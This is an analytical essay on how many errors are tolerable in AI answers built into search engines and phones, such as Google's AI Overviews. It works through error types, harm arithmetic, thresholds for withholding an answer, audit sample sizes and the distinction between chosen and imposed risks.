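# Acceptable error rates for AI answers built into search engines and operating systems

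## How AI answers became part of search and operating systems, and what counts as an error

An AI answer in a search engine is a short text that a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more) writes in reply to a query, and that the search engine shows above its usual links. Phones and computers also have assistants that answer questions, and their operating systems can automatically summarize messages and alerts. Many people come across this text while searching for something or using their phone, without having sought out an AI. All of these systems make mistakes, and how many are acceptable is unsettled. No regulator or standards body appears to have set a tolerable-error threshold, the highest error rate at which showing an answer is still acceptable. Whether that threshold should be stricter for built-in text than for an assistant someone chose to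 open depends partly on how much choice each product leaves users and on what counts as an error.

### From an experiment to a fixed feature

The most widely seen of these features is Google's AI Overview, the AI-written answer at the top of some search results pages. It began in 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people had to turn on in Search Labs, Google's testing area. In May 2024 Google made overviews a standard part of Search in the United States, including for people who had never joined the experiment. On the same day, it announced a "Web" filter that shows only links (9to5Google, 2024). The experiment continued under a new name, but Google warned on a help page that turning it off would not remove all overviews.

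Google's AI Overviews spread quickly, from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025, according to earlier research cited by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, a conversational version of Search. EconoTimes notes in *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* that the two figures cannot be added together because Google has not disclosed how far the audiences overlap. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined the two products into one search experience.

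Google Search has no setting to turn off AI Overviews. Google's current help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, classes them as a core feature, like knowledge panels (Google's fact boxes), and offers only the Web filter, which users must select after each search. The page also warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes." In *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search*, Corbett (2026) tried two workarounds. Adding "-ai" to a query removes the overview, but users must type it every time and it interferes with searches about AI. Chrome users can also make the Web filter their default by pasting a line of code into the browser's settings, but Corbett then lost top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the search bar's calculator.

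Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reproduces Google's explanation for not letting users turn the feature off. Google begins by saying that it tested AI Overviews extensively in Search Labs to learn where they help most. That is a reason to show overviews on some searches and not others, but it does little to explain why people who want none can't turn them off.

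Institutions cannot turn off AI answers in Search either, as a dispute over American schools showed in November 2026. Google announced that, from early 2027, Search and its Gemini AI tools would be "entirely off" for school pupils' accounts until administrators turn them on (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Rogelberg (2026) explains in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that a school that bans AI also loses the search engine, because nobody can disable AI Mode and AI Overviews within Search. Google's reason, given in the headline of TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*, is that the two can no longer be separated. Google did promise that overviews for schools would guide pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just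 Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, dismisses this concession as a refusal to engage with what the schools had asked for.

The controls Google added in 2026 still do not let readers opt out of AI Overviews. Since the end of August, website owners everywhere have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI search features, including AI Overviews, EconoTimes reports. On November 30, Google announced a setting that lets people keep their search history while withholding it from AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

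Some smaller search engines let users turn AI answers off. Brave Search turned on AI summaries for everyone in March 2023 but included a setting to disable them, and by 2025 DuckDuckGo let people choose how often its AI answers appear, including never. Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023 and began placing AI-written answers on the results page itself in July 2024.

Operating systems also added AI features. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in October 2024, and owners had to turn it on themselves. Three months later, a software update turned it on by default on compatible iPhones, though owners could still turn it off in the settings. One feature condenses multiple notifications into a line or two on the lock screen. Apple suspended these summaries for news apps in January 2025 after several false headlines. On Android phones, Google has been replacing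 its older voice assistant with Gemini, which users open by voice or by holding a button. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into Windows as a sidebar in 2023, then remade it in 2024 as an ordinary app that owners can uninstall.

### How a search answer is made

Google does not publish how AI Overviews work in detail, so accounts of them combine the company's descriptions with outsiders' measurements. The process has four steps.

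The system first determines whether to show an answer. Xu and colleagues, quoting Google's documentation, report that an overview should appear when AI adds something to the ordinary results and the system has "high confidence in the quality of the responses." Google holds overviews back on sensitive, explicit, fast-changing or dangerous topics, but does not publish its criteria or cut-offs. Withholding means showing no AI answer for such reasons, and the activation rate is the share of searches that show one.

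How often Google shows an AI overview depends heavily on the query, and people who type full sentences see far more overviews than people who type two keywords. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a server in Virginia over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 13.7% returned an overview. The share rose to 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". It was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health, so Google's caution about sensitive topics is uneven. These figures do not give the rate for Google as a whole, because half of the trending searches concerned sport. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions averaging 44 words each in September 2026, and 96.4% returned an overview.

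Once the system has decided to answer, it retrieves web pages. The model receives these along with the question and writes from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Engineers call this general method retrieval-augmented generation. The pages can come from outside the top search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query.

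In the third step, a version of Gemini tailored to Search condenses the retrieved material and entries from Google's database of facts into a few paragraphs. Finally, the system adds citations, which are links the reader can open to check a statement. Xu and colleagues found at least one citation in every overview they collected, with a median of eight. Agnoli and colleagues found none in 327 of their 3,481 overviews. Citations were missing from 17.6% of overviews on high-risk health questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

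A notification summary is simpler. The model condenses text already on the phone, so it doesn't search for pages or list citations. The source is the alert itself, which the reader can open to check the summary.

### Five degrees of choice

These products differ in what users must do before the AI text appears and in what they must do to remove it.

| Degree of choice | Examples | How the user avoids it |
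|---|---|---|
| A separate app the user opens | ChatGPT, the Gemini app, Copilot in Windows since 2024 | Leaves it closed |
| A feature the user switches on | Google's search experiment of 2023–24; Apple Intelligence at its launch | Leaves it off |
| A feature that is on until switched off | AI answers in Brave Search; most of Apple Intelligence since January 2025 | Changes a setting once |
| A feature with no off switch | AI Overviews | Uses a filter or workaround |
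| Text that arrives unasked | Notification summaries on iPhones | Changes a setting once |

The first two rows are opt-in assistants, AI systems that a person uses only after choosing to open them or switch them on. The other three are default features, which are on from the start and stay on unless the user turns them off, where that is possible. An opt-in assistant can have roughly as many users as a default feature. EconoTimes reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026 and 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app in August, which are of the same order of magnitude as Google's count for AI Overviews.

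The order of the last two rows is debatable. iPhone owners can permanently turn off notification summaries, but Google users cannot permanently turn off overviews. However, Google users typed a question and expected a reply, while lock-screen summaries appear without the user asking anything. The scale therefore combines two factors, whether people can opt out and whether they asked for anything, and either might justify a stricter limit.

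Some products don't fit neatly into one row. Agnoli and colleagues describe overviews as opt-out, which is generous because opting out lasts for only one search unless the user changes the browser's search settings. People used to open AI Mode deliberately, but on phones, a tap on "Show more" under an overview and a follow-up question now take them there. The AI tools will be off by default for school accounts, but administrators, not pupils, will decide whether to turn them on.

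Products also move between rows. Google's overviews went from the second row to the fourth in about a year, and Apple Intelligence went from the second to the third in three months. Copilot in Windows moved in the opposite direction. An error rate that seemed tolerable when a feature was an experiment for volunteers may therefore persist after the feature reaches people who did not opt in.

### What counts as an error

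The simplest kind of error is a false statement of fact. For example, when someone asks for a museum's opening hours, the AI overview might list Monday at ten even though the museum is closed on Mondays.

A claim can also lack support from the page cited for it. Suppose an overview gives a train fare as £12 and links to a timetable that lists no fares. The fare may well be correct, but the overview has a grounding error, meaning that the claim doesn't match its source. A grounded claim can also be false, as when an overview copies last year's hours from the museum's own website. Xu and colleagues give real examples of grounding errors. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, when its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a ticket seller for the Coachella festival that none of the cited pages mentioned.

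An omission leaves out something the user needed to know. An answer on whether a common painkiller is safe to take daily might give the correct dose and fail to mention that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it. Every sentence is true, and the reader with an ulcer is worse off. (Xu and colleagues use the label "omitted" for something else, a claim that no cited page addresses. In the terms used here that is a failure of grounding.)

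Harmful advice is a recommendation that would injure someone who followed it, such as telling a person with a mouldy shower to mix bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. The physicians' grading lists that Agnoli and colleagues used contain similar items, including one that deducts points for advice to double up on the blood thinner warfarin after missing a dose.

The last kind of error is a false statement about a person or firm. A searcher might read in an overview that a local plumber was convicted of fraud, because the model merged two people with the same name. The victim is usually someone other than the reader and may never learn that the answer appeared.

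One sentence can contain several kinds of error. Agnoli and colleagues describe an overview that told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Their grounding check flagged the advice as unsupported, but such a check can't show whether it was also medically wrong. Across their whole sample, the accuracy of overviews was unrelated to how well the citations supported them, so a low rate of unsupported claims is poor evidence of a low rate of false ones.

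### Claims, answers and searches

Even for a single kind of error, the rate depends on the denominator, which can be searches, overviews or individual claims. Xu and colleagues counted all three. Their 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, from which their software extracted 98,020 separate claims, or about 13 per overview.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of those claims, or 980, were false. The share of overviews containing at least one false claim depends on how the false claims are spread. If each claim has the same independent chance *p* of being false, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 12.2% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 13. If the false claims are instead concentrated in overviews where every claim is false, they affect only about 75 overviews, or 1%. Multiplying either share by the activation rate gives the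 share of searches that return a faulty answer.

| Rate counted per | False claims scattered | False claims bunched |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1% | 1% |
| Answer | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Search, all trending queries (13.7% activation) | 1.7% | 0.14% |
| Search, questions only (64.7% activation) | 7.9% | 0.65% |

The last row assumes that answers to questions are as long and as accurate as the rest. Even so, the same product at the same level of accuracy yields correct figures ranging from 0.14% to 12.2%. A company defending its product and a critic can both be truthful when the company quotes the rate per search and the critic quotes the rate per answer. The rate per search also falls whenever the system answers fewer queries, even if its answers get no better.

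A limit set per answer would be demanding. By the same formula, keeping 99% of 13-claim answers free of scattered falsehoods would require the system to get no more than about one claim in 1,300 wrong. Longer answers would need an even lower error rate, and the number of claims in an answer depends on how finely one divides the text. When two human readers went through 100 overviews for Xu and colleagues, they found 273 facts that the software had missed, in addition to the 1,379 claims it had extracted, which puts the true count nearer 16 per overview than 13.

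An error rate per claim leaves out omissions, because a missing warning is not a claim. Omissions can be counted only per answer, and only if someone has first written down what a complete answer would contain, as the physicians did for the health questions.

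## The arithmetic of harm, base rates and withholding an answer

A wrong answer does damage only if someone accepts it and something depends on it. A rough estimate of the damage from an AI answer feature therefore multiplies five quantities:

harm = searches × activation rate × error rate × reliance on wrong answers × severity

Here, the error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, reliance is the share of wrong answers that readers accept, and severity is the average loss each time a reader accepts one. Suppose a search engine shows AI answers on 200,000 of 1 million searches. If 5% of the answers are wrong, readers accept half of the wrong ones, and each acceptance wastes ten minutes, users lose 50,000 minutes, or about 830 hours. Halving any factor halves the total, so a company can reduce harm by showing fewer answers or getting readers to check them, without making the model more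 accurate.

Multiplying averages works only if the factors vary independently, and they probably don't. Suppose nine in ten answers concern everyday matters, with an error rate of 5% and a severity of 1, while the tenth concerns medicine or money, with an error rate of 45% and a severity of 10. The average error rate is 9% and the average severity is 1.9. Multiplying them gives an expected harm of 0.17 per answer, before allowing for reliance. Calculating each group's contribution separately and adding the two gives 0.50, almost three times as much.

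### Counting wrong answers by the hour

Published estimates of wrong answers usually just multiply the number of searches by the error rate. The best-known estimate, "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour," comes from a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). TechSpot put the number above 57 million. Google (2025) reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 factual test questions through Google for the Times and found 9% of the answers wrong. Together these figures give 51 million wrong answers an hour, and rounding the error rate up to 10% gives TechSpot's figure.

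That calculation assumes an AI answer on every search. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of the trending searches they ran, which would cut the count to about 7 million. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found them on 67% of the queries they submitted for the United States in 2025, which would make the count 34 million.

These counts are all estimates. Google's figure of 5 trillion is a minimum, and Daily Tribune (2026) reported in March that the volume was still growing. Neither activation rate comes from a sample of Google's traffic. Xu and colleagues used trending searches (those currently popular or rising fast), while Aral and colleagues used nine collections of real queries, at least one of which consists of questions. In Aral and colleagues' worldwide data, 60% of questions returned an AI answer, compared with only 12% of searches for a particular website,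 so the activation rate depends heavily on the mix of queries.

The error rate has a similar weakness, because multiplying it by all searches assumes that ordinary queries are as hard as the test questions. A Google spokesperson objected that Oumi's test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) concedes that the hourly figures are hard to pin down. Even an exact count of the wrong answers displayed would not show how many people believed them or what they lost.

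### When an answer is worth showing

Setting an error limit above zero means weighing the harm from wrong answers against the benefit of right ones, since the best way to minimize harm alone would be to show no answers. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *b* the benefit to a reader who accepts a right answer, and *c* the harm to a reader who accepts a wrong one. Readers accept a share *R* of right answers and a share *W* of wrong ones. Both *b* and *c* are measured relative to what the reader would have got from the ordinary links, so withholding the answer has a value of zero.

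Showing the answer brings an expected gain of *p·R·b* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*W·c*. It is worth showing if

*p·R·b* ≥ (1 − *p*)·*W·c*

To find the highest tolerable error, write *e* for 1 − *p*. The condition becomes (1 − *e*)·*R·b* ≥ *e·W·c*, or *R·b* ≥ *e*·(*R·b* + *W·c*), and so

tolerable error = *R·b* / (*R·b* + *W·c*)

Suppose accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and readers accept 90% of right answers. If they accept only 40% of wrong answers, the highest tolerable error rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.6), or 36%. If they accept 80% of wrong answers, it drops to 22%. These rates seem high because harm of only four times the benefit implies a fairly trivial question, as the other rows of the table show.

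| Cost of a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of a right one | Tolerable error if readers accept 40% of wrong answers | Tolerable error if readers accept 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 69% | 53% |
| 4 times | 36% | 22% |
| 20 times | 10% | 5.3% |
| 100 times | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.22% | 0.11% |

If the share of wrong answers that readers accept doubles, the tolerable error rate falls by at most half. Moving from the top row to the bottom row cuts that rate by a factor of several hundred. If built-in answers differed from opt-in assistants only in how carefully people check them, there would be a modest case for a stricter limit, and the subject of the question would matter far more than the product.

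The benefit may differ too. Someone who opens an assistant has chosen a task they expect it to help with, while someone who searches may have wanted only a link. Halving *b* has the same effect on the threshold as doubling *W*. The rule also leaves out the time people spend reading an answer they then ignore. If everyone loses a tenth of *b* this way, the 36% in the example falls to 32%.

Measuring *b* and *c* against the ordinary links matters because those links can also mislead. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test did not address whether traditional search results would have given people better answers. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how much such a comparison can matter, using invented figures for radiologists who read scans with an AI's help. These radiologists misjudge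 20% of cases, but would misjudge 23.5% without the AI. It leads them to abandon a correct judgment in 8% of cases and saves them from a mistake in 11.5%.

Lehner and Yeo's main point is that whoever deploys the AI calculates its value differently from the people it serves. In their example, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But a hospital review would identify most of the cancers missed because of the AI and almost none of those found because of it. Subtracting the expected blame leaves the hospital with 0.15, so it would do better to refuse a tool that helps its patients.

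A search company may face the opposite incentive. Nobody reviews a bad search afterwards, so few of the losses are likely to reach the company, while it can easily see the gains. Google reported that overviews increased usage by over 10% in the United States and India for the kinds of query that show them. A company that counted only its own losses and gains could therefore tolerate more errors than its users should.

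### Chow's rule and confidence targets

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave engineers a version of this rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right classification, 1 for a wrong one, and *d*, somewhere between 0 and 1, for declining. The system minimizes its expected penalty by answering only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − *d* of being right. If *d* is 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

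Chow's penalty for declining is the same quantity as the tolerable error above. Rescaling the three outcomes for a search answer (a gain of *R·b*, a loss of *W·c*, or nothing) so that a right answer has a penalty of 0 and a wrong one has a penalty of 1 gives withholding a penalty of *R·b* / (*R·b* + *W·c*). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) shows that this penalty can vary from case to case, so a search engine could apply one cut-off to film times and a far stricter one to drug doses.

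To apply the rule, a system only needs to know whether its confidence is above or below the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with an 80% cut-off need not know whether its confidence is 88% or 96%, because it answers either way. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as a language model's are.

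Common tests of language models also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. Of the ten widely used AI tests reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Letting a model look things up does not remove the problem, because this kind of grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing.

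Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model then scores highest on average by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula) and 9 points at 90%. In the search example, if readers accept 40% of wrong answers, the implied target is 64% and the penalty is about 1.8 points. If they accept 80%, the target is 78% and the penalty is about 3.6 points.

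Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider that impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They can instead choose targets somewhat arbitrarily, since the target only has to be stated clearly in the test. A search company has to choose an actual number, even though its users differ widely in how much a mistake would harm them.

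Google's number is unknown, but its two conditions for showing an overview, added benefit and high confidence, correspond roughly to *b* and *p*. Its caution on dangerous topics suggests that it also considers *c*.

Covid searches show how much such a policy can change. When Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. They attribute the rise to the change of government in the United States. Google might also have become more confident in its answers, and an outside test can't distinguish that from a lower threshold for showing them. Only half of the AI answers on Covid came with citations, compared with 92% on other subjects, so readers had less to check them against.

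### Cut-offs and averages

The tolerable error derived above is the highest chance of error at which a single answer is still worth showing. The average error across all answers shown will normally be lower. If the cut-off is 36% and the answers' chances of error are spread evenly between zero and 36%, the average is 18%. If most answers are nearly certain to be correct, the average could be 1% or 2% with the same cut-off.

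A low average error rate can also hide answers that should be withheld. Suppose 90% of answers come from a group with a 2% error rate and the other 10% from a group with a 72% error rate. The average is 9%, the same as Oumi found for Google, but the second group's error rate is twice a 36% cut-off. Withholding that group would remove a tenth of the answers and lower the average to 2%. Outsiders can estimate an average by asking questions and grading the replies, but to check whether answers meet a cut-off, they need the company's confidence scores or a way to identify the high-error group.

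*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a system in which one program drafts answers, another scores them, and the first draft to reach a threshold score is released. Cho and Sun prove that raising the threshold does not necessarily lower the error rate among released answers. An organization therefore needs experts to grade a sample of the answers that would be released at each threshold.

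Cho and Sun tested this method on questions about financial reports, allowing at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. As experts graded more samples, the share of questions the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, with roughly 1.2% of the released answers wrong. Simple rules based on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Even Cho and Sun's method left about three-quarters of the questions to people, which gives some idea of how many answers a strict limit can withhold.

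Users usually have no confidence score to go by. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies what someone should do when a system is excellent on one question and wrong on a similar one, with no visible difference between them. In his model, questions lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at points scattered randomly along it. It must estimate the answers between these points, and its uncertainty is greatest in the middle of a long gap. The density of these points is λ, and *q* measures how much error the user can tolerate, so *q* is high when little is at stake or checking is easy.

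A "blind" user must decide whether to rely on the AI before knowing where a question falls. Gans shows that relying on it is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). Reasoning from the average gap gives 1/(6λ), half the true figure, because it ignores that a question is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. He compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge with equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters, but 80% of the walk across is on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but 80% of the walk is still on the long ones.

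A user who could see the gaps would skip the worst questions and gain from the rest. By Gans's formula, such a user would get about a third of the value of perfect answers when blind use is worth nothing. Gans applies the blind case to organizations' "use it by default" policies, and it also fits built-in search answers, where one company makes the blind choice for all users, whose tolerances for error vary widely. Withholding answers is the company's main way of avoiding the gaps for them. The model is very simplified, though, and does not distinguish accepting right answers from accepting wrong ones.

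### Does scale justify a stricter limit?

Reports of millions of wrong answers an hour imply that a product this large should be held to a higher standard. The arithmetic does not support this on its own. The net effect of a feature is

answers shown × (*p·R·b* − (1 − *p*)·*W·c*)

with averages inside the brackets. Ten times as many users means ten times as many people misled and ten times as many people helped. The number of answers shown can't turn a net benefit into a net loss, and it does not appear in the formula for the tolerable error. Scale would also be a poor way to separate built-in answers from opt-in assistants, since the largest assistants have audiences of a similar order of magnitude.

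Scale affects how much a company should spend on accuracy. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, Google would show about 78 million an hour. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point would then prevent about 780,000 wrong answers an hour. The same improvement might cost a small search engine as much and prevent only a few hundred wrong answers an hour. A large company can therefore owe its users a lower error rate even when its current rate is low enough to justify showing answers.

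Any case for a lower tolerable error rate has to rest on something that tends to come with scale. The most obvious candidate is weaker checking, which would raise *W*. People who never chose to consult an AI may not realize they are reading one, or may trust the answer because it appears at the top of a familiar page.

Search engines may also have a different mix of users and questions from AI assistants. An assistant's users have decided to use AI, whereas a search engine serves nearly everyone. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers see more overviews because they tend to type full questions. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong, and the effect was larger among people with less education. Search engine users also ask about everything from football scores to chest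 pain.

The same mistake can also reach everyone at once. Suppose a million people ask the same question. One system gives each of them a separate 1% chance of a wrong answer, and another has a 1% chance of giving all of them the same wrong answer. Both produce 10,000 wrong answers on average, so if each wrong answer wastes an hour, the expected loss is the same. But some harms grow faster than the number of people misled. For example, a false report that a bank has failed could lead its customers to rush to withdraw their money. If harm grew with the square of the number of people misled, the shared mistake would be about 100 times worse on average.

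It is unclear how often AI Overviews repeat a mistake in this way. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in traditional results in every category they examined. But the Times reported that Google may write a new response each time, so the same query can produce a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later. A shared mistake is also easier to notice and can be fixed for everyone at once, so this argument is strongest when the mistake does damage quickly.

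Harm to third parties is harder to justify by the benefits to readers. If an overview falsely calls a plumber a fraudster, correct answers to other people's questions do not compensate the plumber. The rule can account for this by adding *h*, the average harm to third parties per wrong answer shown, which makes the tolerable error *R·b* / (*R·b* + *W·c* + *h*). With *h* at twice the reader's benefit, the 36% in the earlier example falls to 20%. This still assumes that one person's gain can fairly offset another's loss, which people who object to imposed risks usually reject.

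### Rare dangers among ordinary questions

Withholding answers to dangerous questions seems an easy way to prevent the worst harm, but dangerous questions are rare, and this makes even a good filter wasteful. Suppose 1% of searches are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1 million searches, it would produce these results:

| | Withheld | Shown |
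|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dangerous searches | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 harmless searches | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The filter withholds about five harmless answers for every dangerous one. If only 0.1% of searches were dangerous, it would withhold about 53 harmless answers for every dangerous one, even with the same error rates.

This can still be worthwhile. Suppose 9% of the answers are wrong in both groups, readers accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and accepting a wrong answer to a harmless question does 4*b* of harm. Each harmless answer is then worth about 0.53*b* on average, so five of them are worth roughly 2.7*b*. The filter is worth using once accepting a wrong answer to a dangerous question does more than about 50*b* of harm. To decide whether to turn the filter on, a company therefore needs to know how common dangerous questions are and how bad the consequences would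 be, as well as how accurate the filter is.

Base rates also affect the overall error rate, which can be low even when answers to rare, dangerous questions are often wrong. If answers are wrong 50% of the time on the dangerous 1% of questions and 1% of the time on the rest, the overall error rate is only about 1.5%. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does 100*b* of harm on a dangerous question and 4*b* on any other, and that readers accept the same share of wrong answers in both groups. The dangerous 1% of questions would then account for 93% of the harm. Halving the error rate on the ordinary questions would lower the overall rate to about 1% without making answers to the dangerous ones any more accurate.

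A general audit may include very few searches from such a group. In a random sample of 4,326 searches, the size of Oumi's test, about 43 would come from a group that makes up 1% of searches and about four from a group that makes up 0.1%. Gans recommends reporting the worst clusters of questions alongside the average. To do this, auditors would have to choose those clusters in advance and sample them separately.

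### How many tests a rare error requires

If readers accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a limit of one wrong answer in 10,000 implies that accepting a wrong answer does about 11,000 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The ratio might be close to that for an answer that saves a minute's reading but could poison someone if it is wrong. Ruling out such rare errors takes a great many tests.

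Suppose an auditor asks *n* independent questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of this would be 0.9999ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which takes 29,956 questions. Cho and Sun's test gives the same number when there are no errors. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a close approximation, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free answers, and below 1 in a million about 3 million.

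Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests if there are no wrong answers, and about 47,000 if there is one. Testing several subjects separately also requires stronger evidence, because a bad system could pass by luck in any of them. To keep the chance of any such mistake at 5% across 20 subjects, a simple correction requires about 60,000 tests without an error in each subject, or 1.2 million in all.

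The grading has to be extremely accurate too. With so many answers to check, auditors usually use another AI, and the Times noted that this checker can make mistakes. If it wrongly rejected one right answer in 1,000, a flawless search engine would appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 tests. If it wrongly accepted bad answers, a dangerous system could pass. People could recheck every answer the checker rejected, but to find the bad answers it accepted, they would have to recheck the accepted answers too.

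The result applies only to the system and the kind of questions the auditor tested. Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the AI stays fixed from testing through deployment. Google replaced the model behind AI Overviews between Oumi's tests in October 2025 and February 2026, and each such change would require new tests.

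## Chosen and imposed risks: the argument from consent and the limits other fields set

The rule for when an answer is worth showing adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can allow a feature that leaves some people worse off. Suppose that for nine users in ten, the harm of accepting a wrong answer is four times the benefit, *b*, of accepting a right one. For the tenth, who mostly asks about medicines, the harm is 100 times *b*. All of them see the same number of answers and accept 90% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. The average harm is then 13.6*b*, and the highest acceptable error rate for the group is about 14%. At an error rate of 9%, which is well within that limit, each of the nine gains an average of 0.68*b* per answer shown, while the tenth loses 2.78*b*.

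The tenth user could leave an opt-in assistant closed, but avoiding a default feature is harder or impossible. This user's own limit is 2.2%, more than six times stricter than the group's. Under the argument from consent, the other nine have no right to overrule that limit, because people may accept risks for themselves that others are not entitled to impose on them.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, made a version of this argument in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance each year of dying from it, and can decide whether the climbing is worth that risk. People who live below a dam don't choose the risk they face, and most of the dam's benefits go to people further away. HSE observes that people want the risks others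 impose on them to be much lower than the ones they accept for themselves.

The dam is a harsher case than a search answer, because the person who reads an AI Overview is also the person it is meant to help, and can ignore it. But the reader doesn't get to decide beforehand whether the error rate is low enough for the kind of question they ask. That is a reason to set a stricter limit on built-in answers, but it doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be.

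### Starr's thousandfold ratio

In the best-known estimate, published in *Science* in 1969, Chauncey Starr concluded from American accident statistics that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975) reexamined his data in *Revealed Preferences* to test the ratio.

Starr assumed that accident records show which risks a society has accepted, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He estimated the risk of death from several voluntary and involuntary activities, and the benefit of each in dollars per person. He plotted risk against benefit and drew a curve through each group. In both groups, the accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit. For the same benefit, the voluntary curve showed a risk about 1,000 times higher than the involuntary one.

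When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same points by computer, neither kind of risk rose with the cube of the benefit. Voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, and involuntary risk with roughly its sixth power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio separates them. With these exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk falls in proportion to the benefit to the power of 4.2, so it drops from 1,000 down to 1 when the benefit grows only about fivefold.

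Starr's estimates of benefit were not accurate to within a factor of five. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national output might fall without it. Otway and Cohen started from the utilities' output and got no more than $100. His curve for involuntary risks also rested on four points. One was natural hazards, which have no benefit, so Starr had to place that point arbitrarily. Two of the others were driving and commercial flying, which many people would call voluntary.

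Starr also took growing use of a technology as a sign that the public had accepted its risk. Car travel, for example, had spread as it became safer. Otway and Cohen point out that Americans' real disposable income rose about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car. The same objection applies to citing the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews as evidence that people accept their error rate. The objection is stronger in this case because users have less choice about seeing AI Overviews than people had about buying a car.

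Starr attached caveats to his figures, and Otway and Cohen complain mainly that others repeated the figures without the caveats. Otway and Cohen accept that choice and personal control affect which risks people will take, but they call any fixed ratio between chosen and imposed risks speculative.

### Asking people what they would accept

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. The participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For each one, they said whether its current risk was acceptable, whether it was safer than it needed to be, or how many times safer it would have to become.

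In half of the cases, people judged that the activity should be safer. This undermines Starr's method more than any disagreement about the curves, because existing accident rates can't show what people accept if people consider so many of those rates too high.

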